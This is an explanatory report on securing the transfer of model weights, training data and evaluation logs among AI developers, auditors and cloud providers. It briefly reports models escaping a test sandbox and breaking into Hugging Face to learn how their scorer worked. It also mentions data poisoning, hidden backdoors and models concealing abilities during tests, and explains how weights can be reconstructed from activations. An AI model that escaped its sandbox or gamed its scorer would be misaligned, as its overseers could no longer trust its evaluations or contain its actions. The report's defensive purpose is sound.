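# Securing the transfer of model weights, training data and evaluation logs between AI developers, auditors and cloud providers

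## The files, the parties and the basic safeguards

Companies that develop large AI models often have to put valuable files on somebody else's machines, or let outsiders examine files they would rather not hand over. Secure transfer covers deciding who may receive a file, sending it, keeping it unreadable on the way and checking on arrival that nobody has changed it. Hospitals and research laboratories do much the same with their own records, but a single copy of one AI file can be worth far more, and the recipient may well be a competitor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. In its share filing of October 2026, it warned investors that major cloud providers also compete with it with their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

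Model weights, training data and evaluation logs differ considerably in size and in what someone could do with a copy.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, many billions of them in a large model, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the think tank RAND, lists only two other things a thief would need. One is the computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Those models are now several generations old,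 but the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it makes weights worth stealing.

A rival company could immediately train stolen weights further or serve the model to its own customers, at negligible marginal cost according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build a model, which a rival might learn from.

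A criminal group or hostile state that stole a model's weights would gain a capable model that nobody supervises. As long as only the developer runs the model, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are "effectively meaningless". The safeguards on a stolen closed model would be equally weak or weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the two cases and adds that stolen weights might come without any of the mitigations that apply to open ones.

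Someone who can alter a model's weights can sabotage it without copying them, for example by making it perform worse or preparing a targeted attack on its users. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, lists both consequences. A person who opened the altered file would not notice the change, because weights are long lists of numbers that look much alike.

It is hard to say how often model weights have been stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, counted one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both findings can be true because a leak is not necessarily a theft. The lack of a confirmed theft is also fairly weak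 evidence that none has occurred, since thieves and victims have little reason to disclose one.

The size of the file follows from simple arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

"Parameters" here means the individual numbers. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes (16 bits, a common format), produces a file of 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes. This imaginary model is the running example from here on. Storing each number in a single byte would halve the file but reduce precision somewhat. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

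### Training data

Training data are the text, code, images and recorded human work that a model learns from. They can be larger than the weights. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, five times the size of the running example. Much of this material comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so a thief would often gain little that they could not have bought or collected over time.

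The sensitive part is the material a developer commissions for itself, such as problems written by specialists, graded answers and the instructions to the graders. A rival can use it to work out how the company trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how valuable such know-how is. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. They also explain that methods are hard to protect because, unlike weights, which a company can gather on a few guarded servers, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and suppliers hold some of them.

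A breach at one supplier, Mercor, shows part of the problem. Mercor recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to help produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services, to harvest login credentials. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that an extortion gang then claimed to hold up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. If the claim is true, twice as much data as in the running example left the company without anyone stopping it.

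It is less clear whether customers' datasets were also stolen. Nolan called reports of this unconfirmed, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) went further and described training methods as exposed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, customers mainly feared that other laboratories would see how they train their models. Contractors filed five lawsuits alleging that Mercor could have leaked their addresses and Social Security numbers.

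An attacker may want to sabotage training data rather than steal it. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples that teach the model a fault. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the threats that grow as AI systems become more valuable targets. A developer that receives files from a supplier therefore has to check what they contain as well as who else has read them.

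### Evaluation logs

An evaluation tests what a model can do or will do. Its log records the prompts, the model's outputs, reasoning text and tool calls (the commands it issued to other software), and the scores. A log is usually tiny compared with the weights, but it can still be worth stealing, largely because of the reasoning text.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often withhold these steps from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these traces can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes them especially valuable for training another model. Distillation means training one model on another's output, and it is adversarial when done without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who had been coaxing hidden reasoning out of its models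 since early July 2026, without breaking encryption or entering a database. OpenAI has since hardened its models against this. In its own automated tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluation log that contains the raw reasoning would let an attacker get it without having to extract it from the model, so the log needs protection at least as good as the model's.

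Test questions and answers are sensitive because a model that has seen them in training will score well whatever its real ability. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI first said the models were after the test solutions, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the attack seemed to aim mainly at understanding how the scorer worked. On either account, the models were seeking evaluation material.

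A saboteur's interest in logs is simple enough. Delete the failures or change the scores, and a dangerous model passes.

### Who sends what to whom

Most transfers involve a developer and either a cloud provider or an auditor, and the most common reason is that the developer rents computing hardware. *CloakLM* describes how a developer serves customers by running its model on rented chips in shared data centres in many places, where the same weights stay unchanged across millions of requests. In the running example, complete 2-terabyte copies sit for long periods on machines the developer does not own. At the present scale, a developer can hardly run everything on its own machines. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

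Auditors test models, and sometimes the security of the companies that build them. Irregular, a firm whose staff helped write Gekker and colleagues' agenda, sells model evaluation, security assessment and auditing to AI laboratories and governments. Auditors can do a lot without receiving the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it shared unreleased weights only with its partner Microsoft, and that outsiders used its most capable models through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company now also plans to embed outside evaluators.

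Developers also receive files, such as training data from a supplier like Mercor. A reviewer who ran none of the tests may want to read the logs to check that the published scores match what happened.

None of these parties can simply trust the others. The cloud provider may sell a competing model. An auditor has reason to hide its prompts from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. Any party may also include people working against it. Anthropic's filing mentions insiders and people who might seek jobs there under false identities, as well as state-backed hackers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Choosing how strong an attacker to plan for is a separate decision, and RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, provide a scale for it.

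### Identity, permission and encryption

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. An auditor's employee authenticates herself by logging in with a password and a security key. Her authorisation might let her send prompts or read last week's logs, but it should almost certainly not let her copy the weights. Many systems record these permissions in a scoped credential, a short-lived token that allows only named actions on named files.

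Someone with a stolen credential can pass as its owner and do whatever the owner is allowed to do, which is presumably why the LiteLLM attackers wanted credentials. Tight permissions limit the damage, since a token that only allows its holder to read one log cannot be used to release the weights.

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, which is a short secret number. Someone who obtains the developer's 2 terabytes in encrypted form, but not the key, can learn almost nothing from them. A common key length is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is small enough to send in a text message. An alarm that watches for large volumes of outgoing data would not detect a key leaving.

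Where encryption applies matters as much as whether it does:

- Encryption in transit covers data while they cross a network. It defeats a wiretap, and it ends when the data arrive.
- Encryption at rest covers data on a disk. A thief who walks off with the disk gets nothing, but any program that opens the file with the key sees the contents.
- Encryption in use covers data while a processor works on them. This is the difficult one, because ordinary chips compute on unscrambled numbers, and whoever controls the machine can in principle read those numbers from its memory.

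RAND's guide recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, but neither measure protects them while a rented machine is running the model. A trusted execution environment, a processor feature that keeps memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's operator, is meant to do so. It is used together with attestation, a signed report of which software the machine is running. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of protection fourth in importance among the security priorities they considered.

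The simplest form of encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock a file. Another form uses a public key, which anyone may know, to lock the file and a private key, which the recipient keeps, to unlock it. This lets a sender get a secret to somebody far away without first sharing a secret key. Public-key encryption is slow on large files, so a sender normally encrypts the 2 terabytes with a key of the first kind and then encrypts only that 32-byte key with the recipient's public key.

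### Hashes and signatures

Encryption keeps a file secret. The basic tool for checking that the right file arrived is the hash, a short value that a program computes from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash whatever the file's size. Changing one bit anywhere in the 2 terabytes produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the original. The sender computes the hash before the transfer, the receiver computes it again afterwards, and they compare the results.

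Research institutions routinely do something similar. *The Modern Research Data Portal* (Chard et al., 2018) describes how Globus, a service that moves scientific data between institutions, compares checksums at the source and the destination. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents. Simple checksums catch accidents such as a dropped packet, but an attacker can often alter a file without changing its checksum, so protecting against sabotage requires a cryptographic hash.

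Even a good hash can fail to reveal tampering if it is sent with the file, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature makes such a swap detectable. The sender signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that value. For a transfer of many files, the sender signs a single list of all their hashes, called a signed manifest, and the receiver checks each file against it.

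A valid signature does not guarantee that a file's contents are trustworthy. If somebody poisons a dataset a week before the supplier signs it, the signature will still verify.

### Keeping permission, carriage and keys apart

The main idea behind the designs that follow is that different systems, or even different parties, can handle authorization, transfer and key storage. One system controls who may have which file. Another moves the encrypted file but never holds the key. A third holds the key and releases it only to a recipient it has independently verified. An attacker who takes over only one of these systems could approve requests, obtain encrypted data or obtain a key without the file it decrypts, but could not read the file.

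A developer wants to send documents to a laboratory in a locked box. A release clerk decides which boxes may go to whom, and a courier carries them. A key holder in another building gives the laboratory the key after verifying that the person asking is from there. A thief who bribes the courier, or bribes the clerk to send the box to his address, gets a box he cannot open. If he robs the key holder, he gets the key but not the box.

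The key holder can stop a corrupt clerk only by checking requests independently. If the key holder just telephones the clerk to ask whether a request is in order, the clerk says yes, and the thief gets both the box and the key. Three people still have separate jobs on paper, but bribing the clerk is now enough. The same thing happens with computers when the key service relies on the permission system's approval without checking the request itself, or when one administrator's account controls everything.

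In a computer system, the control channel does the clerk's work of carrying the messages that decide and direct a transfer, and a separate data channel does the courier's work of carrying the files. Scientific networks already keep the two channels separate, mostly for speed, in the design that Chard et al. describe.

However carefully the parties divide the work of a transfer, two weaknesses remain. The party carrying the encrypted files can still lose or destroy them, so the arrangement protects secrecy better than it protects delivery. And once the recipient decrypts the files, it has readable copies that the encryption no longer protects.

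## Deciding what has to move and whom to guard against

Not sending readable copies is the surest way to keep them off somebody else's machines, and usually the cheapest. RAND's 2024 report on model weights notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file, and that an interface designed to resist copying can serve them instead.

A cloud provider that runs the model needs the weights, but an auditor often does not.

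### Four arrangements for an auditor

The arrangement that moves the least data is an interface through which the auditor sends prompts and receives answers, while the 2 terabytes of weights stay where they are. The developer can extend the interface to return some of the model's internal values as well. But the developer can read every prompt, which is a problem for an auditor who wants to keep its tests secret.

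The auditor's staff can work on the developer's premises, using the developer's machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this with company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential papers in a closed room and takes no part in decisions the papers might improperly influence.

The two parties can also load the weights and the tests into one protected machine that neither can look inside, and take out only the agreed results. Or the developer can give the auditor a full copy to run on its own hardware. A full copy gives the auditor the most freedom, since the auditor can work without the developer's help or knowledge. It is also the only arrangement that the developer cannot end by switching something off.

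### How deep the auditor can look

Where the auditor works is separate from how much of the model it can see. Researchers usually describe this depth of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it in the most detail.

With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads outputs but sees nothing inside the model. The auditor may still get things ordinary customers do not, such as the raw reasoning text, versions saved during training, a version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and the option to turn off the filters on prompts and answers. This access is enough to find many dangerous abilities. But the auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable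 for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to change the model. The auditor might fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or read its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer once in 10,000 attempts on average. Log-probabilities would show the auditor that 0.0001 probability on the first attempt, whereas an auditor who sees only outputs would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the answer in 10,000 attempts.

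White-box access covers all of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and its gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the result. With these, an auditor can look for things the outputs do not reveal, such as an ability the model conceals during tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models as of January 2026. The evidence that these methods find more than output testing does comes from open models.

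The same paper defines three access levels by depth of access, information and time. AL1 means black-box access and minimal information, AL2 grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 white-box access and comprehensive information. A full copy of the weights would not be enough for AL3, which also includes details of the training data, complete internal test reports, the separate safety filters and more than 20 business days to use it all.

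People use these labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts raw reasoning text in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities, in their lowest, "black-box" tier, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat them as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but they leave activations out of their list for AL2 and first include them at AL3. An auditor who signs a contract for "grey-box access" therefore cannot be sure of seeing any activations, and would do better to have the contract list each item.

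### RAND's scale of attackers

Any of these arrangements can be secure against an amateur but not a foreign intelligence service. RAND therefore sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines each security level by the category it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
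| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Limits on access, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, a system for managing keys, encryption of every transfer |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
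| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on output, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage with no outside network connection, eight independent layers |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It grouped these attacks into nine categories. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker. Eight of the attacks were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so a company that plans for criminals may never have considered them.

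These scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 security. Persistent attackers do better than that. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 64% for 20 attempts. RAND's description of OC4 includes states that can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

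The report's most useful point for transfers is that strong security in one place does not make up for a less secure copy elsewhere. If a developer keeps its weights at SL4 and gives a copy to an auditor that keeps it at SL2, a thief only has to defeat the SL2 protections. An auditor that receives the weights therefore has to be about as well protected as the developer, which is hard for a small research organisation. An auditor that works through an interface mostly relies on the developer's security, although it still has to protect its login and the results.

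The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, which therefore deserve some caution. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The scale also covers only the theft of weights. A developer cannot use it to work out whether somebody could alter the weights, poison a dataset or rewrite a log, all of which matter during a transfer.

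### The attackers in a transfer

Five kinds of attacker are particularly relevant when a file or a login crosses from one organisation to another.

- An interceptor taps the network between the parties and, even if they encrypt everything, can see how much data moves and when.
- A developer's insider has a valid login and a reason to be in the system. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The insider may also be under pressure, since the 38 attacks include bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired.
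- A cloud administrator controls the machines on which the weights run and may be able to read their memory. Hurel and colleagues describe access to this infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.
- A careless or dishonest auditor has the developer's permission to be there. RAND lists "organizationally approved access" among its attacks.
- A counterparty who tampers wants to change something rather than steal it. A developer could show the auditor a tamer model than the one it sells. An auditor who can write to the model could plant a backdoor, and either of them could edit the log.

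The best-known leak of a language model's weights happened because the developer gave out full copies. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had vetted, but the complete model still ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame inadequate protection as well as human and technical error.

Attackers can also steal an honest auditor's login. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft that businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records, which they searched for more credentials. No auditor was involved, but attackers could steal an outside evaluator's access to a model in the same way. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys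 against this kind of theft, and credentials that expire automatically, because a login that still works after the audit gives an attacker more time, and nobody has much reason to watch it.

### How far security should limit access

What developers share with outside assessors has mostly depended on the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an account of outside assessments in August 2025. According to Hurel and colleagues, it gives these assessments three functions: confirming that the developer's own tests are sound, checking its claims by independent methods, and adding skills or staff that it lacks. Outside testing complements the developer's own and does not replace it. Access has varied a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of how they work. But outside evaluators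 of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week with each.

Brundage and colleagues want much more. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has black-box access and accepts the company's statements largely at face value. The paper puts the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty. AAL-2 takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. The auditor also checks that the model it tested is the one the company deployed. At AAL-3, several auditors have white-box access and monitor the company for years. AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors, with the kind of certainty an arms control treaty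 would need.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It estimates that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if substantial investment began soon. It calls for auditors to have access that is deep enough to satisfy the public and secure enough to satisfy the company. But a company that refuses access without a good reason should expect the auditor to count the refusal against it.

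Hurel and colleagues start instead with what could go wrong. They held three workshops in late 2025, consulted 39 experts, and drew up a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes little. Prompting a model gets a medium rating for theft, since a patient attacker can train an imitation on the answers. Reading the model's internals gets a high rating for theft and for accidental exposure. Changing the internals is the riskiest, with high ratings for manipulation, for getting around safeguards, for turning the model to harmful uses and for access that persists after it should have ended. They conclude that evaluators should ask for only the access a particular test needs.

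The proposals conflict over fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they say is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. The RUSI matrix puts it in the most dangerous category. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the RUSI ratings describe what an attacker could do with the access before the report suggests controls such as fine-tuning in an isolated environment. Charnock and colleagues already assume such controls when they call the risk small. The remaining disagreement is about how well the controls work, and neither side has much evidence. Companies rarely disclose incidents, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they rate are hypothetical.

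Who supported or wrote each paper may also matter a little. Google supported the RUSI work, though it may not share the report's views, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from evaluation organisations that would gain from more auditing. I would not dismiss either paper on those grounds, since both give their reasoning in some detail.

A harder conflict is over how many people can have access to the weights. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless authorised access is cut to roughly the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the strict view is right, a single audit team of ten could take up much of that limit. RAND's solution is a more restrictive interface that lets people work with the weights without being able to copy them. This seems right, and it weakens the case for denying outsiders deep access on security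 grounds alone. The RUSI matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, so the high rating for theft applies to both. An auditor who can access activations but not the weights file is a smaller risk than that rating implies.

### What law and commitments require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies that sign the Code of Practice detailing this requirement, published in July 2025, commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". This can include access to the model's internals and to versions without safety measures, where appropriate. The Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations.

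The Code does not specify how deep appropriate access must go. It mentions three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a signatory must provide at least AL1 and may also provide activations, but is not generally required to provide them. They present this as an interpretation and warn that following best practice will not necessarily satisfy the Code.

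In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators would presumably do much of their work on the developer's premises or systems, so the pledges do not imply that anyone will receive a copy of the weights.

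Export law can matter when weights cross a border. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence for many exports of the most capable closed models' weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals are allowed to see, so an audit can raise export questions even if no file moves.

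### An auditor who needs activations but not a copy

Suppose an auditor wants to check whether the trillion-parameter model conceals an ability during tests. The auditor needs the model's activations but not the weights themselves. The obvious solution is an interface that returns the activations along with each answer.

That produces a surprising amount of data. Suppose that the model has 100 layers and that each layer passes on 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token. Each token then yields

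100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 megabytes

After about 625,000 tokens, or 470,000 words, the auditor has received 2 terabytes of activations, as much data as the weights. An alarm triggered by the volume of outgoing data would have to ignore this traffic, so a thief could hide the weights in it.

The activations can also give away the weights. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list y:

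y = Wx

Someone who sees both x and y for enough different tokens can solve for W. If x has 16,000 entries, 16,000 suitably varied tokens are enough in principle, although rounding makes the result approximate. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered parts of models in related ways. The developer can make this much harder by returning activations from only a few layers, and never from both sides of the same multiplication.

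A better solution is to move the auditor's program to the model. Here the program is a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and scores how likely the model is to be hiding something. If the probe sends out one 4-byte score per prompt, 10,000 prompts produce 40 kilobytes, which is little enough for the developer to inspect before it leaves. This works in every arrangement, so the choice among them depends on which attackers the parties need to guard against.

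| Arrangement | Interceptor | Developer's insider | Cloud administrator | Careless or dishonest auditor | Counterparty who tampers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface with a probe | Sees encrypted traffic | Can read the tests | Gains nothing new | Can leak scores or lose its login | Developer can substitute another model |
| Developer's premises | Has little to tap | Can watch the tests | Gains nothing new | Can carry out notes or bring in a device | Developer can substitute another model |
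| Shared protected machine | Sees encrypted files on their way in | Cannot see the tests if the protection holds | Cannot read either side's files if the protection holds | Gets only the agreed results | Neither can change the files unnoticed, but the developer can load the wrong model |
| Full copy | Sees an encrypted file | Cannot see the tests | The auditor's provider may read the weights | Can leak the whole model | Developer can send the wrong model, and the auditor can alter its copy |

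The full copy can be ruled out, since it exposes the most and gives this auditor nothing it needs. The shared machine looks best in the table, but every entry in its favour depends on hardware protection, and developers have so far tried such audits only on small models. For an audit that has to start next month, the developer's premises are probably the best choice if the tests remain valid when the developer can watch them. The developer should supply the computers, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, as RAND points out. For work lasting months, an interface with a probe is more practical, and the auditor can withhold some prompts until the final days to limit what the developer learns.

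None of the four stops a developer from presenting the wrong model. A signed hash cannot show that customers are using the file the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop a statistical signature from the tested model's pattern of answers and compare it with the model on public sale. The auditor can do this from its own office with an ordinary customer account, preferably one the developer does not know about.

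## Separating permission from data movement

For years, research laboratories have sent each other datasets larger than the model weights a cloud provider needs. Many use a design Chard et al. call the Modern Research Data Portal, in which one computer grants permission and others transfer the data. Its users have published their measurements, including what went wrong, so it is a good starting point. But its designers built it for speed and largely for open science, and it needs several additions before it can carry confidential data.

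### One server for everything

Older data portals work much like the first web server, which Tim Berners-Lee designed in 1989 to help researchers exchange data. One computer stores the files, checks who each visitor is, finds the requested file and sends it. This design is simple to build and works well for small files.

An old data portal is slow for large files because the program that sends them also holds the list of users. The institution therefore has to keep the program behind the firewall that guards the office network, and every byte passes through both that firewall and the web software. The portal is also unreliable. Someone who loses one small download can click again, but someone fetching thousands of files needs software that detects each failure and retries, which Chard et al. consider hard to add to an old portal.

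Their remaining complaint is that old-style portals are complex, which makes them harder to secure. Each institution writes its own login pages, permission lists and transfer code, and has to patch them quickly when someone finds a flaw. These portals have a large "attack surface", meaning there are many places where an attacker could try to get in. Everything valuable is on the same machine, so a flaw in the search page could give an attacker both the user database and the files.

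### Three jobs on separate machines

The newer design became practical around 2015. The portal is still an ordinary web server behind the firewall. It lets people search for data and controls who may access each dataset, but it doesn't store or send the files. When a user requests a dataset, the portal returns a reference to a copy on another machine.

That other machine is a data transfer node, a server that only moves files between storage and a fast network. An institution can add more nodes as traffic grows without changing the portal's code. An outside service directs the transfer. In Chard et al.'s version, this is Globus, which the University of Chicago runs in the cloud. Globus checks identities, sends instructions to the nodes and monitors the transfer until it finishes.

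The control channel links the portal, Globus and the nodes, while the data channel runs only from node to node. The machines can be in different places, for example with the portal in a public cloud and the data in a laboratory, or the other way round.

This design is appealing largely because it leaves the portal's builders little code to write. Chard et al. fit the core logic into 42 lines, which create a shared folder, copy the requested data into it, give one named person permission to read it and eventually remove the share. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, a program reads the list of approved users for each experiment and gives them access to the data, so nobody has to add them by hand.

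### One transfer from login to restart

Suppose an engineer at the developer wants to send the 2-terabyte model to a cloud provider, and both companies run Globus software on their nodes. Globus was not designed to transfer AI models, but the steps would be the same as for climate data.

1. The engineer opens the portal, which redirects her browser to Globus and from there to her employer's login page. She enters her password only on that page. Globus acts as a broker and never sees it.
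2. Globus returns a short code, which the portal exchanges for access tokens. Each token has an expiry time and a purpose, such as transferring data. If the two companies' nodes accept different identities, she has to prove both, and the transfer needs a token for each.
3. The portal sends Globus a request that names the two sets of nodes and the location of the files at each end. Globus checks the request against the permissions.
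4. Globus contacts both nodes over the control channel. The receiving node picks a port, a number that directs an incoming connection to the right program, and starts listening on it. Globus passes the number to the sending node, which connects straight to the receiver and sends the files.
5. If the two nodes' checksums for a file differ, the file goes again.
6. If the connection fails, Globus keeps retrying, for a long time if necessary, and can restart an interrupted transfer. It records the transfer as complete only when every byte has arrived and passed the check.

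Engineers call this a third-party transfer because the computer giving the instructions neither sends nor receives the data. The nodes use a protocol called GridFTP, which can split the data across several connections and nodes. None of the data passes through the portal, the engineer's laptop or Globus itself.

The tokens are broader than the scoped credential a developer would want. A token limits what its holder can do and for how long, but permission to read particular files comes from a separate list of which people or groups can access each folder. The developer has to restrict both the token and the list.

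During clean-up, removing the share ends the recipient's access to the folder but doesn't delete the files in it. Unless someone deletes them, an extra copy of the weights could remain in the nodes' storage for months.

### Which ports carry what

According to Globus, current nodes use port 443 for control and ports 50000 to 51000 for data by default. An administrator can tighten the firewall rules, with some loss of convenience.

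| Port and direction | What it carries | How far an administrator can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| 443, incoming | Control messages, management of the node, downloads by browser | Globus sends control messages from eight IPv4 addresses and one IPv6 block; anybody else loses some functions |
| 443, outgoing | Requests to Globus, settings, software updates | Amazon's cloud addresses |
| 50000–51000, incoming | Files arriving | The partners' addresses |
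| 50000–51000, outgoing | Files leaving | The partners' addresses |

The receiving node opens one or more data ports when a transfer begins and closes them when it ends, so no program listens on them between transfers. Globus says this differs substantially from having 1,001 ports permanently listening.

Control ports differ on older installations. A diagram from ESnet, the US Department of Energy's network for science, lists 443, 2223, 2811 and 7512, and version 4 of the Globus server software used 2811. An administrator who upgraded without revising the firewall rules may have left unneeded ports open.

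The rules can also make a node almost one-way. If they stop a node from connecting out to other nodes' data ports, it can receive files but cannot send them to another server. This would suit a cloud provider's receiving node, which has no reason to send weights anywhere. However, the version of Globus for personal computers always opens the connection itself, whether it is sending or receiving, so a laptop could still fetch files through the node's incoming ports. The provider would also need to limit those ports to the developer's addresses.

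### The network zone around the nodes

The nodes sit in a part of the network called a Science DMZ. A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is an area between an organisation's internal systems and the outside world. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) explains that scientists often had fast long-distance links but slow transfers, usually because of problems in the last stretch of network at their own institution.

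The worst problem was packet loss. A network carries a file in small packets. When one goes missing, TCP, the protocol behind most transfers, treats the loss as congestion, slows down sharply and recovers only gradually. In 2012 a failing part in an ESnet router dropped one packet in 22,000, and the router's own error monitoring did not report it. That sounds harmless, but a standard formula for the maximum speed of a TCP connection gives a different impression:

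speed = (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × (1 ÷ √loss rate)

Take packets of 9,000 bytes and a round trip of 53 milliseconds, which Zurawski, Dart and Schopf (2019), in *CC\* Data Movement Workshop and Exhibition*, give for the path from Berkeley in California to Argonne. The limit is then

(9,000 ÷ 0.053) × √22,000 ≈ 25 million bytes per second

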